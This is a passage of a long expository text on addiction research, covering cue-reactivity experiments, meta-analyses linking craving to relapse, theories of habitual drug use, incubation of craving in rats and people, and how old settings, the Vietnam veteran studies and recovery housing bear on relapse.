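*Testing the PPAR hypothesis of tobacco use disorder in humans* describes a cue-reactivity session with smokers. Each smoker first takes four puffs of a cigarette, so that everyone has had nicotine equally recently. Sensors then record heart rate, blood pressure, skin temperature and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. For the drug cue, the smoker lights a cigarette and holds it for 30 seconds without puffing. For the neutral cue, the smoker sharpens a pencil and holds it as if writing. The smoker rates craving during the cue and again 15 and 30 minutes later.

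Researchers compare a smoker's response to a cigarette with their response to a pencil because the smoker's heart might beat faster simply from handling something while researchers watch. Cue reactivity is the difference between the two responses.

Other experiments adapt this method. In alcohol studies, people often handle water or juice and then their favourite drink. Brain-scanning studies mostly use pictures or other visual cues, which featured in 85% of the 415 studies covered by *Parameter Space and Potential for Biomarker Development in 25 Years of fMRI*. *A Scoping Review on Cue Reactivity in Methamphetamine Use Disorder* (Seow, Ong and colleagues, 2020) found neutral cues that included pine cones and footage of tropical fish.

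*Meta-analysis of cue-reactivity in addiction research* (Carter and Tiffany, 1999) combined 41 studies of people addicted to alcohol, cigarettes, cocaine or heroin. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a plus sign means the value was higher with drug cues than with neutral ones.

| Measure | Effect of drug cues |
|---|---|
| Craving, all groups | +0.92 |
| Craving, alcohol | +0.53 |
| Craving, other drugs | +1.18 to +1.29 |
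| Sweat gland activity | +0.40 |
| Heart rate | +0.26 |
| Skin temperature | −0.24 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.92 means the average craving rating with a drug cue is higher than about 82% of ratings with a neutral cue. For heart rate, the figure is about 60%.

Later work on smokers found the same contrast. *A Meta-Analysis of Cue Reactivity in Tobacco Cigarette Smokers* (Betts, Dowd and colleagues, 2021) analysed 128 publications and found that smoking cues had an effect size of 0.71 on craving. *Cue-reactivity targeted smoking cessation intervention in individuals with tobacco use disorder* reports that the same meta-analysis found an effect size of only 0.19 on skin conductance and no significant effect on heart rate, blood pressure, salivation or skin temperature.

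The bodily signs are not enough to tell which account is right. In smokers, a faster heartbeat and more sweating look like the effects of nicotine, as Stewart and her colleagues would expect. But people withdrawing from alcohol or heroin also sweat and have a racing heart, so in drinkers and heroin users the same changes look like withdrawal. The changes may also show only that the person is excited or alert.

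The problem with self-reports is that a smoker holding a lit cigarette can guess what the researchers expect and may report more craving as a result. The larger effects on reported craving therefore do not prove that craving is the better measure of a cue's power.

### Do cues and craving predict use?

Robinson and Berridge cite a 2022 meta-analysis as evidence that craving is important. It combined 237 studies with 51,788 participants. In every study, researchers measured cue exposure, reactions to cues, or craving before they measured drug use. Relapse meant any drug use by people who had been abstinent.

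The results are odds ratios. The odds of relapse are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9. An odds ratio of 2 doubles these odds to 2 to 9, which is a risk of 2 in 11, or about 18%. If the risk starts at 50%, doubling the odds raises it to about 67%. Doubling the odds therefore less than doubles the risk, and the difference is larger when relapse is common.

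| What was compared with later use | Odds ratio | A 10% risk becomes | A 50% risk becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to drug cues | 2.28 | 20% | 70% |
| Bodily or brain reaction to cues | 2.15 | 19% | 68% |
| Craving during cues | 3.01 | 25% | 75% |
| Craving reported without cues | 2.16 | 19% | 68% |
| All measures together | 2.05 | 19% | 67% |
| All measures, relapse only | 1.72 | 16% | 63% |
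| All measures, corrected for missing studies | 1.31 | 13% | 57% |

The meta-analysis describes 2.05 as the effect of a one-unit increase in cues or craving. The studies used many different scales, so this unit does not correspond to one point on a particular craving scale. Expressed as a correlation, the result is about 0.2, so cues and craving account for roughly 4% of the variation in later use. The link is real, but it is a weak basis for predicting what one patient will do.

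The corrected figure of 1.31 allows for studies that found little and may not have been published. The researchers warn that this correction is unreliable when results vary as much as these do. Even so, the true odds ratio is probably below 2.05. The link is also weaker for relapse than for drug use in general. It is weaker over longer periods too, with an odds ratio of 2.37 for use on the same day and between 1.63 and 1.73 for longer intervals.

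Craving can still separate patients at higher and lower risk of relapse quite well. *How Long Does Craving Predict Use of Methamphetamine?* (Galloway and Singleton, 2008) cites a study of 2,645 smokers who rated their craving a day or two after quitting. A year later, 16% of those with the strongest craving were abstinent, compared with 31% of those with the weakest. The odds ratio was about 2.4, but most people in both groups were smoking again.

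Galloway and Singleton's study followed 691 methamphetamine outpatients, who rated their craving each week from 0 (none) to 100 (the strongest they had ever experienced). Higher craving predicted use in the following week, and the link weakened over longer intervals. After adjustment for other factors, each point of craving raised the probability of use by 0.28%, while use in the previous week raised it by 33%. A rise in craving from 0 to 100 therefore predicted only about as much as having used the week before.

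The evidence is less consistent for other drugs. *Psychological factors predicting patients' risk of relapse after enrollment*, a review of 45 prospective studies mostly of stimulant and opioid users, concludes only that craving may predict relapse for some drugs.

*Cue reactivity and its relation to craving and relapse in alcohol dependence* examined this link in the clinic and in daily life. Researchers showed 80 inpatients five minutes of alcohol adverts and five minutes of soft-drink adverts. Median craving was 14 out of 100 after the alcohol adverts and 5 after the soft-drink adverts. About 39% of patients reported no extra craving after the alcohol adverts. Heart-rate variability, a measure of how much the time between heartbeats varies, rose when alcohol appeared on screen.

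The researchers followed 68 of these patients after discharge and asked them to record the adverts they saw. Within three months, 66% had drunk alcohol and 40% had drunk at least six units on one occasion. Neither craving in the clinic, nor the heart response, nor the number of alcohol adverts patients saw predicted who would drink.

This is weak evidence that cues don't matter. With so few patients, the study could easily have missed a link as modest as the one in the meta-analysis. Only 37 of 58 patients returned their advert diaries, and those who didn't were more likely to have drunk. The adverts were also for brands not sold in the Netherlands, where the patients lived, and an advert may be a much weaker cue than a favourite drink within reach. But the study shows that patients can react measurably to alcohol cues without that reaction being a useful warning of relapse.

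### Brain reactions to cues

Brain scans could be a better measure than heart rate or craving ratings. *Cue-Elicited Brain Activity and Treatment Outcomes in Substance Use Disorders* (Evohr, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) combined 51 studies with nearly 1,800 participants. Drug cues produced more activity than neutral cues in several regions, including the insula, which helps people sense the state of their bodies, and the cingulate cortex, which is involved in attention and control.

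Only 14 of the studies, with 456 participants, could show whether brain scans before treatment predicted its result. Patients with less activity in the insula and parts of the cingulate cortex did better. Patients with more activity in another part of the cingulate cortex also did better, so a strong brain reaction to a drug cue does not always predict a worse result.

These findings need larger studies because positive results seem suspiciously common in the published research. Of 25 brain-scanning studies that used cue responses to predict treatment outcomes, 24 found a significant link, according to *Parameter Space and Potential for Biomarker Development*. Even if the true correlation were 0.3, a study of 40 people would detect it only about half the time. Negative results may have gone unpublished, or researchers may have tested many brain regions and reported those that predicted outcomes.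 Evohr and colleagues found signs of reporting bias in three of the regions that predicted outcomes, though not in the insula.

They also found that the brain's response to cues fell more with treatment than with placebo. But for this comparison they pooled studies that had reported a significant difference, which makes the result much less informative.

### Do medicines that reduce craving reduce drinking?

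If craving during cues causes much of people's drinking, medicines that reduce this craving should generally reduce drinking too. Nieto, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging meta-regression to test if medication effects on cue-induced craving are associated*, compared 36 cue experiments with 139 clinical trials. Nine medicines appeared in both, including these five:

| Medicine | Craving during cues | Heavy drinking | Failure to abstain |
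|---|---|---|---|
| Memantine | −0.45 | +0.19 | +0.38 |
| Olanzapine | −0.36 | +0.05 | −0.07 |
| Naltrexone | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Acamprosate | +0.05 | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| Varenicline | +0.14 | −0.15 | −0.10 |

The figures are in standard deviations, and negative numbers favour the medicine over the comparison treatment. Memantine reduced craving most but did not seem to reduce drinking, though its results are very uncertain. Acamprosate helped people abstain without reducing their craving in response to cues.

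Across the nine medicines, Nieto and colleagues found no significant relationship between a medicine's effect on craving and its effect on either heavy drinking or abstinence. The slope for heavy drinking was 0.25, in the expected direction, but its standard error was 0.19, so the true slope could be zero or more than twice the estimate. They calculated that their analysis had a 98% chance of detecting a relationship of this size, but that is hard to reconcile with such a large standard error, and nine medicines are too few to rule out a useful link.

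The results show that researchers shouldn't choose medicines on cue-induced craving alone. In an earlier analysis, the same laboratory had more success predicting trial results from experiments in which people drank alcohol. Medicines that made alcohol less stimulating and more sedating, and reduced craving after drinking, tended to do better in trials. People's responses after a first drink may therefore be a better guide to how well a medicine will work than their craving at the sight of alcohol.

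### Drug use on autopilot

To explain why craving and drug use are so loosely connected, Stephen Tiffany proposed in *A cognitive model of drug urges and drug-use behavior* (1990) that practised drug use runs automatically, like changing gear for an experienced driver. When Daniel was drinking every evening, he could come home, open the fridge and start a beer while thinking about something else. Each step set off the next, so he didn't need to crave the beer to drink it.

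On this theory, craving takes mental effort. It arises alongside the automatic routine when the fridge is empty and Daniel has to work out how to get a beer, or when he has decided to stop drinking and tries to block the routine. Tiffany (1999), in *Cognitive Concepts of Craving*, adds that craving should therefore compete with other demanding mental tasks.

Some evidence supports the theory. Seow and colleagues describe an experiment in which methamphetamine users made more mistakes on an attention task after seeing drug cues. Those who craved more made more errors of one kind, but not of another. The theory also fits the finding in *A cognitive processing model of alcohol craving* that craving, drug use and bodily reactions are only modestly related.

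Absent-minded lapses are the clearest cases of use without craving. Robinson and Berridge retell a story by the psychologist Edwin Guthrie, who was telling a visitor that eating an apple was an excellent way to avoid smoking when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. He was so used to smoking after eating that he had lit a cigarette without noticing.

It is harder to say how common such lapses are. Galloway and Singleton cite a study that contacted people a year after residential treatment and asked what had caused their first relapse. Only 7% blamed craving, while 21% blamed impulsive action. But people may misremember why they relapsed, and someone who acted on a sudden craving might reasonably call that an impulse.

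Robinson and Berridge cite research on flight attendants that challenges the idea that craving comes from blocked use. Attendants who smoke typically feel little craving during a long flight, but it rises towards the end, when they will soon be able to smoke. If being unable to smoke were enough to cause craving, they should crave cigarettes throughout the flight. Tiffany could reply that nothing on a plane starts the smoking routine, so there is nothing to block. That is plausible, but it means craving depends on what people expect to be able to do, as well as on whether something stops them.

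Buying drugs is a better test because it often takes planning. Nadia may have to raise money, find a dealer who has heroin, agree a price and avoid the police. She can't do all this automatically, since the problems change from day to day. Tiffany's theory allows for effortful planning but predicts that craving will accompany it. A calm decision would be harder for the theory to explain. If Daniel bought whisky on Tuesday for a party on Saturday without feeling any particular desire for it, he would be neither following an automatic routine nor making an effort driven by craving.

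### Habits and goals

Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins developed another influential theory of automatic drug use. *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* discusses their theory alongside Tiffany's because both describe a shift from deliberate use to habit. In Everitt and Robbins's account, a person first takes a drug for its effects. After repeated use, cues come to trigger drug-taking directly, and control moves towards the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits.

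Researchers usually test for habit by making the reward less valuable. In one such test, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness. The rat later returns to the lever, but pressing it no longer delivers anything. The rat should now press less if it was pressing to get the food, but about as much as before if it was pressing out of habit.

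Robinson and Berridge have three main objections to the habit theory. An animal may keep pressing a lever because a cue makes it want the drug intensely, rather than out of habit. The dorsolateral striatum is also involved in wanting, so activity there does not prove that someone is acting from habit. Drug habits in animals typically appear only under special training schedules that may not resemble human drug use.

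Everitt and Robbins have since suggested that addictive habits have a "Must Do!" quality that ordinary habits lack. This helps explain why addiction feels different from absent-mindedly taking the usual route to work. But Robinson and Berridge point out that if this quality is a strong motivation, then much of the explanation comes from motivation rather than habit.

Lee Hogarth goes further and argues that people mostly seek drugs because they expect to value the effects. In his experiments with Henry Chase, smokers chose tobacco less often once it had become less valuable to them, as would be expected if they were acting towards a goal. A tobacco cue still increased their choice of tobacco, whether or not its value had fallen. Hogarth and Chase concluded that the effects of expected value and cues on choice add together. Daniel might go to the bar because he expects a beer to cheer him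 up, and seeing the pumps could then make him more likely to order one.

This explains planned buying better than habit does. It also fits the evidence that people use fewer drugs when rewarded for abstaining, since they are weighing what each choice will bring. But it doesn't require them to choose well. Someone who feels miserable may overvalue an hour of relief and undervalue the job they could lose.

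Habit explains small, familiar steps more convincingly than it explains relapse as a whole. After four weeks in a residential programme, Daniel had to go to the bar, order a beer and pay for it before he could drink. Once the glass was in front of him, he could have raised it to his mouth without deciding to.

### Is craving a cause, a sign or a by-product?

Experiments that expose some people to drug cues and others to neutral ones give good evidence that cues can cause drug use. They don't show that craving is the reason, because cues may also affect attention, expectations or habits, and researchers cannot provoke craving alone. Brief training in regulating craving has reduced cigarette smoking, which suggests that craving contributes to smoking, though such training may also teach people to resist a cigarette for other reasons.

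People can take a drug without craving it. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had tried them equally, but they chose cocaine more often. Robinson and Berridge call this unconscious wanting. It could also be simple learning that the users were unaware of. Under either explanation, they didn't choose the cocaine button because they felt a desire for it.

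Reducing craving also does not always reduce use. In the laboratory study, lorcaserin reduced craving, but participants chose cocaine over money more often. The results for memantine and olanzapine are similar, though only for craving during alcohol cues.

Craving is probably a partial cause of drug use, particularly when getting the drug takes effort. It helps explain why Nadia would cross a city to find heroin, but not why Guthrie lit a cigarette while praising an apple. At other times, craving may result from successfully resisting the drug. If Daniel leaves the bar without drinking and spends the evening thinking about beer, his craving is high partly because he hasn't had any.

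Craving is a useful but limited warning sign. A doctor can measure it quickly, because a single question predicts later use about as well as a longer questionnaire. If Daniel's craving has risen sharply since his last appointment, his doctor has a reason to ask what has changed. She should ask whether he has alcohol at home and whether he plans to go back to the bar even if he reports no craving.

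## Why the response to cues can grow during abstinence

In 1986, the psychiatrists Frank Gawin and Herbert Kleber described three phases of abstinence in 30 chronic cocaine users. Gawin (1989) later summarised the phases for family doctors in *Cocaine Abuse and Addiction*. The first is a crash, in which the desire for cocaine gives way within hours to a desire for sleep. The second is one to ten weeks of boredom and joylessness. In the third, which can last for months or years, the low mood has lifted, but the sight of a mirror, a razor blade or white powder can still bring on a craving that lasts minutes or hours.

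Li, Venniro and Shaham (2016), in *Translational Research on Incubation of Cocaine Craving*, credit Gawin and Kleber with the idea that craving in response to cues grows during early abstinence. Nobody tested it at the time. Inpatient studies soon showed that cocaine users' unprompted craving fell during the first month, and researchers largely forgot the idea until they found a similar effect in rats.

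### The rat experiments

In *Incubation of cocaine craving after withdrawal*, Grimm, Hope and colleagues (2001) trained rats to press a lever for cocaine in two three-hour sessions a day for ten days. The rats came to take about 55 infusions a day. The researchers then withdrew the lever for 1, 2, 4, 7, 15, 29 or 60 days. They used a different group of rats for each wait and tested each rat on only one day, so earlier tests could not affect the result.

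On the test day, the researchers brought back the lever and the red light that had signalled that cocaine was available, but pressing the lever no longer delivered the drug. After six to eight hours, when the rats had almost stopped pressing, the researchers brought back the tone and light that had accompanied each infusion. In both stages, rats pressed least after one day without cocaine and most after 60 days, a rise known as the incubation of craving.

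A later review by Lu, Grimm and colleagues (2004) described limits to this incubation effect. The response to cocaine cues stayed high for up to three months but had fallen by six months. The response to a small dose of cocaine did not grow, so the rats had not simply become more willing to press the lever in general. The response to cues for sugar also grew, though for a shorter time, which means incubation is not in itself a sign of addiction.

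One possible explanation is that rats feel worse as abstinence goes on and seek the drug for relief. Wunsch, Mount and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Affective States Are Not Detected in Rats Following an Intravenous Self‐Administration*, tested this with the opioid oxycodone. Rats responded more to the drug cue after 40 days of abstinence than after one, but they seemed no more anxious than rats that had received only salt water, and no less interested in sugar or company. The groups were small and these rats had only mild withdrawal, so the result may not apply to someone like Nadia after six years of heroin. Still, it shows that the response to a cue can grow without obvious lasting misery.

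### When the effect appears

Incubation is most reliable in rats that have had the drug for six to nine hours a day. *Inefficacy of N-acetylcysteine in mitigating cue-induced amphetamine-seeking* reports that rats given amphetamine for only two hours a day responded no more to its cues after 14 days of abstinence than after one. Long access is not strictly necessary, though, because *Profiling prefrontal cortex protein expression in rats exhibiting an incubation of cocaine craving* found incubation with two-hour cocaine sessions. That experiment tested rats after 30 days, so the amphetamine test may have come too early.

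How much the response to cues grows during abstinence, an effect called incubation, depends on both the pattern of drug use and the way the animal abstains. Rats that get cocaine in bursts, as people do in a binge, later show stronger incubation, according to *Dissociation Between Incubation of Cocaine Craving and Anxiety-Related Behaviors*. Rats that gave up methamphetamine for the company of another rat did not show the usual increase in response to cues.

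Findings on sex differences vary by drug and by measure. Funke, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Persistent Neuroadaptations in the Nucleus Accumbens Core Accompany Incubation of Methamphetamine Craving*, found that the response to cues rose similarly in males and females and that the rise lasted until day 100 of abstinence. With cocaine, *Effects of Sex and Estrous Cycle on the Time Course of Incubation* found a rise in both sexes, but the largest was in females tested during estrus, the fertile phase of their cycle.

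### How a connection in the brain gets stronger

The best-supported mechanism involves the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that helps turn motivation into action. It works roughly like this:

1. When a rat meets a drug cue, nerve cells elsewhere in the brain release a chemical messenger, glutamate, onto cells in the accumbens.
2. The glutamate opens channels called AMPA receptors. Electrical charge flows in and excites the accumbens cell.
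3. Before any drug use, most of these receptors keep calcium out. During prolonged abstinence from cocaine, the cells add an unusual type that lets calcium in and, as *Targeting Neuroplasticity in Substance Use Disorders* explains, carries more current.
4. The same amount of glutamate now excites the cell more, so the same cue produces more drug seeking.

When researchers led by Marina Wolf blocked the unusual receptors, rats sought less cocaine in response to cues, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Brain's Mechanism Behind Cocaine Craving Identified* (2008). This suggests that the receptors contribute to craving. A drug that blocked only these receptors might reduce craving without disrupting the ordinary ones, which people need for learning and memory.

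Opioids can cause a related change. In *Acetazolamide inhibition of carbonic anhydrase 4 reverses opioid-induced synaptic rearrangements* (2026), connections in the accumbens of mice had strengthened ten days after their last dose of oxycodone, but not after 24 hours. *AMPA/kainate receptor activation within the prelimbic cortex is necessary for incubated cocaine-craving* (2025) found that the heightened craving for cocaine after abstinence also depends on glutamate receptors in part of the frontal cortex.

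### Does it happen in people?

The best-designed human study is of smokers. In *Incubation of cue-induced cigarette craving during abstinence in human smokers* (2011), Bedi, Preston and colleagues paid smokers $30 a day to abstain and checked daily that they had. They randomly assigned participants to 7, 14 or 35 days of abstinence, followed by one session of looking at smoking pictures while holding a lit cigarette. A separate group had sessions on days 7, 14 and 35. In total, 86 people finished.

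The cues raised craving more after 35 days of abstinence than after 7 on one questionnaire, but on another the randomly assigned groups did not clearly differ. The smokers tested three times showed a larger response on day 35 than on day 14, but only on one measure. Baseline craving, measured before the cues appeared, fell over the same period. About half of the participants did not abstain for the full time, so the results describe people who were able to abstain, at least when paid to.

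Wang, Shi and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Length of Abstinence on Decision-Making and Craving in Methamphetamine Abusers*, tested 139 men in a compulsory rehabilitation centre in China who had been abstinent for between six days and a year. Craving in response to cues was highest in those tested at three months and lower at six months and a year, while unprompted craving was lower the longer men had been abstinent. The main analysis included only men whose craving rose after they saw the cues, so it cannot show whether the share of men who reacted changed over time.

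Li and colleagues report that an earlier study found a rise in the response to cues during abstinence from alcohol, but another found none for heroin. They suggest that the heroin researchers may have missed a rise because they tested no one in the first week. Brain scans also provide evidence against a rise for heroin. Lou, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Cue-Elicited Craving in Heroin Addicts at Different Abstinent Time*, found that heroin pictures activated more brain regions in 18 men after short abstinence than in 19 others after long abstinence. In 2026, Wunsch and colleagues still described incubation in human opioid users as controversial.

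In *Incubation of Cue-Induced Craving in Adults Addicted to Cocaine Measured by Electroencephalography*, Parvaz, Moeller and Goldstein (2016) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 76 people with cocaine addiction as they looked at pictures. The researchers measured the late positive potential, a signal that is larger when a picture holds a person's attention because it matters to them. The participants then rated how much each picture made them want cocaine.

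| Time abstinent (average) | People | Brain response to cocaine pictures (microvolts) | Wanting after cocaine pictures | Unprompted craving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 19 | 0.17 | 3.4 | 26.1 |
| 1 week | 20 | 0.36 | 2.7 | 18.7 |
| 1 month | 15 | 1.26 | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| 6 months | 12 | 1.17 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| 1 year | 10 | −0.27 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The brain response and wanting scores are measured relative to those for neutral pictures. The brain response rose and then fell, much as lever pressing does in rats, but reported wanting only fell. Responses to other pleasant or unpleasant pictures did not show this pattern.

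Parvaz and colleagues suspect that the brain signal is the better guide, because people may lack insight into their craving or give the answer they think researchers want. Li and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why smokers and methamphetamine users did report stronger craving. They suggest that pictures alone may be weaker cues than a lit cigarette or real drug equipment. The brain signal may also measure attention, which can increase when desire does not. In this study, the signal did not correlate with wanting.

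### Comparing different people

The cocaine and methamphetamine studies were cross-sectional, so they compared different people at different stages of abstinence. Differences between those people could look like a change over time even if no one's response to cues had changed.

Suppose 100 people stop using cocaine. Half have a cue response of 2 and half have 0, and these never change. If strong responders relapse more often, perhaps 5 of them and 35 weak responders are still abstinent after a year. The average response among those still abstinent is 0.25, down from 1 in the original group, although no one's response has weakened. This could explain the low brain response in Parvaz and colleagues' one-year group, which contained only ten people.

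This kind of selection can't easily explain the earlier rise, because it would lower the average. But the groups may have differed in other ways. Gawin noted that people who binge on cocaine often go one to five days without it between binges, so some of the two-day group may have been between binges, while the one-month group had stopped. Relapse is less of a problem in Wang and colleagues' sample, because the men had no access to methamphetamine and could not drop out by using it.

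Studies that follow the same people avoid much of this difficulty, but there are few of them and their results differ:

- Among alcohol patients, the response to alcohol cues rose during early abstinence in the striatum, a region that includes the accumbens. Nieto and colleagues report that it did not rise in patients taking naltrexone, who were also less likely to relapse in the first three months.
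- Among heroin inpatients, the brain's response to drug scenes in a film weakened over 15 weeks, according to *The Impaired Response Inhibition and Salience Attribution Model of Drug Addiction* (2025). These patients were receiving medication and therapy, so the result doesn't show what time alone would do.
- In a German clinic, researchers assessed 130 alcohol patients on arrival and 83 of them near the end of stays of 14 to 26 weeks. *Neuropsychological Abnormalities Associated with Alcohol Dependence During Long-Term Rehabilitation Treatment* reports that craving fell, while the pull of alcohol pictures on attention did not change significantly.

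Incubation is well established in rats and plausible in people, with the best human evidence for nicotine and alcohol. It is not yet clear how large the human effect is, or whether it occurs with opioids.

### Why relapse slows down anyway

In most studies, the risk of relapse among people still abstinent is highest at the start and then falls. We might expect it to rise if cues become more powerful over the first months. Parvaz and colleagues suggest that people may be most vulnerable between one and six months after stopping, but they did not record who relapsed.

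Selection explains part of the increase, since the people most likely to relapse tend to do so early, but the Edinburgh results suggest that it doesn't explain all of it.

A second reason is that a cue can only provoke someone who meets it. In the rat experiments, the researcher puts every animal in front of the lever, so the test measures the response to a cue and leaves out the chance of meeting one. Daniel can stay away from his old bar. If he meets n strong cues in a week, and each carries the same independent chance p of making him drink, his chance of drinking that week is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With invented figures:

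| | Strong cues met in the week | Chance of drinking at each | Chance of drinking that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 10 | 3% | 26% |
| Week 8 | 2 | 6% | 12% |

Each cue has become twice as dangerous, but Daniel's weekly risk has more than halved.

Unprompted craving also falls during abstinence, so the response to a cue can grow even as craving after the cue falls. Researchers usually measure the response as the rise in craving from just before the cue to just after it. Suppose Daniel's unprompted craving in the first week is 60 out of 100, and a beer advert raises it to 70. Two months later his unprompted craving is 20, and the same advert raises it to 45. His response has grown from 10 points to 25, but his craving after the advert has fallen from 70 to 45.

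The same arithmetic could account for part of the apparent growth in the human studies, because someone who already rates their craving at 9 out of 10 has little room on the scale to report a rise in response to a cue. This can't explain why methamphetamine users responded less to cues after six months, when their unprompted craving was still low.

The two trends also overlap for only a limited time. Most smokers who quit without help relapse within eight days, before incubation has had much time to develop. In rats, the response to cocaine cues has fallen again by six months, which is consistent with relapse being rare after several years.

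Incubation may matter most when someone leaves a protected place. Daniel met few alcohol cues during his four weeks in the residential programme, so his response to them may have grown without his noticing. He met many of them again within days of going home. His first beer came after almost seven weeks without drinking, but a relapse curve that starts at discharge would show it as an early relapse.

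## Old settings, and why cue exposure therapy disappoints

Daniel stopped drinking in a residential programme and started again in his old bar. Doctors have long known this pattern. *Applying Laboratory Research* (Siegel and Ramos, 2002) quotes Lawrence Kolb, who became the first superintendent of the US government's hospital for addicts in Lexington. Kolb wrote in 1927 that people who had gone several months without opiates mostly felt no desire for them unless they saw someone else take them or met other users in situations they used to enjoy.

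If old settings bring people back to drugs, a clinic could help patients avoid those settings, or it could use extinction to weaken the cues in them. Moving people has had some success, though it is hard to say why, while extinction has mostly been disappointing.

### Back to room A

In the ABA design, an animal learns to take a drug in room A, goes through extinction in room B, and returns to room A for the test. *Renewal of Drug Seeking by Contextual Cues After Prolonged Extinction in Rats* (Crombag and Shaham, 2002) reported one of the first such experiments with drugs. The rats pressed a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine. The chambers in the two rooms looked, sounded, felt and smelled different. One had striped doors, a white light, a running fan and a smell of Vicks VapoRub, while the other had clear doors, a red light, no fan and a smell of vinegar.

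The rats trained for ten days and then had 20 daily two-hour extinction sessions. During these sessions, each press still switched on the light and the pump but delivered no drug.

| Rats | Took the drug in | Extinction in | Tested in | Lever pressing at the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | A | B | A | Back to its level before extinction |
| 6 | A | A | A | Stayed low |
| 6 | A | B | B | Stayed low |
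| 8 | A | A | B | Stayed low |

The first group had spent 40 hours learning that the lever, the light and the pump no longer led to a drug, yet they started pressing again after a change of room. Crombag and Shaham suggest that the room helps the rat tell which meaning of the light applies, which is close to Bouton's account of extinction as new learning. If room A itself had made the rats want the drug, rats that moved to room B after training should have pressed less from the start of extinction, but they pressed as much as the others.

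The last group fits that account less well. In Bouton's fear experiments, leaving the place of extinction was enough to revive some of the response, but these eight rats did not resume pressing in a chamber they had never seen. With drugs, going back to the old place may do more to cause relapse than leaving the place of treatment. If so, Daniel's old bar is a bigger risk to him than a new flat.

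People also react to places. In *Bringing the real world into the laboratory*, a study led by Cynthia Conklin, 72 smokers photographed the places where they did and did not smoke, then rated their craving while looking at pictures of both kinds of place. Pictures of smoking places can provoke strong craving even when they show no cigarettes or lighters. *Combined smoking cues enhance cue-induced craving and smoking behavior* showed smokers their own places together with cigarettes, since in daily life smokers always encounter the two together.

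In another laboratory experiment, smokers had the chance to smoke after seeing each kind of place. About 64% smoked, whichever kind they had seen, but after seeing smoking places they had stronger cravings, started sooner and smoked more cigarettes. These experiments show that places work as cues, but not that renewal occurs, because the smokers had not first gone through extinction somewhere else.

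### The Vietnam veterans

The best-known evidence about leaving a drug setting comes from American soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam. In 1971, the American government feared they would bring their addiction home, so it began testing soldiers' urine before they left. Those who tested positive had to stay about two more weeks to detoxify.

The sociologist Lee Robins and her colleagues then sought out 450 men chosen at random from those who returned that September, and another 450 who had tested positive. They interviewed 95% of the men 8 to 12 months after their return. Hall and Weier (2016) summarise the results in *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans*. In the random sample, 34% had used heroin in Vietnam and about 20% had become dependent. Since coming home, 10% had used heroin and just under 1% had become addicted again. Urine tests supported what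 the men said.

The 1% is a share of all the men, most of whom were never addicted, though people often quote it as the relapse rate of addicted soldiers. If everyone who was addicted after returning had also been addicted in Vietnam, the rate among addicted men was about 5%. Hall and Weier contrast the veterans with patients treated for heroin addiction in the United States at the time, more than 90% of whom went back to heroin within a year. That figure counts any return to use, so it is fairer to compare it with the 10% who used heroin at home. If all of those men had been addicted in Vietnam, as many as half of the addicted soldiers used heroin again. It is more remarkable that few of them became addicted again.

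A change of place is one possible reason, because the men left behind every street, barracks and friend they connected with heroin. But other things changed at the same time:

| Heroin | In Vietnam | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | About 90% | Under 10% |
| Price | About $6 a day | $20 for one street bag |
| Usual way of taking it | Smoking or sniffing | Injecting |
| Family | Far away | Nearby and disapproving |

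The men's use of other drugs helps separate these explanations. They had also taken cannabis, amphetamines and barbiturates in Vietnam, and they went on using them at similar rates at home. If leaving the old setting were enough, their use of those drugs should have fallen too. Hall and Weier think price, supply and disapproval explain the difference better. Most veterans said heroin was easy to find where they lived, so a simple shortage wasn't the reason. But it was weak and expensive, and the efficient way to take it was by injection, which few of the men had done in Vietnam. When asked why they avoided heroin, they mentioned addiction, their health, arrest and what their friends and family would think.

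The end of the war probably helped too, since some men had used heroin to cope with boredom, homesickness and bad sleep. Relief from combat is a less convincing explanation, because they generally took heroin behind the lines or on leave. Many also replaced heroin with alcohol. Three years after their return, more than a third of the veterans had serious alcohol problems, which were especially common among former heroin users.

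Many of the soldiers would also never have touched heroin at home. Most heroin users in Vietnam did not use it every day, and most used it for less than a year, whereas Nadia had injected for six years. The men most likely to use heroin after the war had already used opiates or other illegal drugs before it, so for some of them home was an old drug setting. The few who became addicted again and sought treatment relapsed as often as other American patients.

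Cheap, pure heroin in Vietnam and the soldiers' short history of use seem to explain most of what happened, and the change of place plausibly contributed. Robins's study can't measure how much the change of place mattered, because every soldier who went home left the place, the prices and the war together. Recovery did not undo all the harm. *Twenty-five year mortality of US servicemen deployed in Vietnam* (2001) found that drug use in Vietnam still predicted early death.

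### Recovery housing

Unlike Robins, Leonard Jason and colleagues (2006) could control who moved to a new setting. They randomly assigned 150 people who were finishing residential treatment either to an Oxford House or to the usual aftercare. Oxford Houses are rented homes where people recovering from addiction live together without staff. Residents share the costs and chores, and anyone who drinks or takes drugs has to leave. Two years later, about 31% of the Oxford House group were using alcohol or drugs, compared with 65% of the usual aftercare group. The Oxford House group also earned more, and fewer of them were in prison.

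This is a large difference, and the housing was assigned at random. But an Oxford House changes much more than where someone lives. Daniel would have housemates who don't drink, a reason to get up for work, and the risk of losing his home if he drank. A trial that compared an Oxford House with an ordinary flat in the same new neighbourhood would show how much of the benefit came from leaving the old setting. Someone choosing where to live after treatment doesn't need to know that, though, because an Oxford House provides all of these changes together.

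### Why a familiar dose can kill in a new place

Old settings make drug use more likely, but they can also make it less deadly. Shepard Siegel proposed that the usual cues prepare the body to counteract a drug. If so, the same dose should have a stronger effect in an unfamiliar place.

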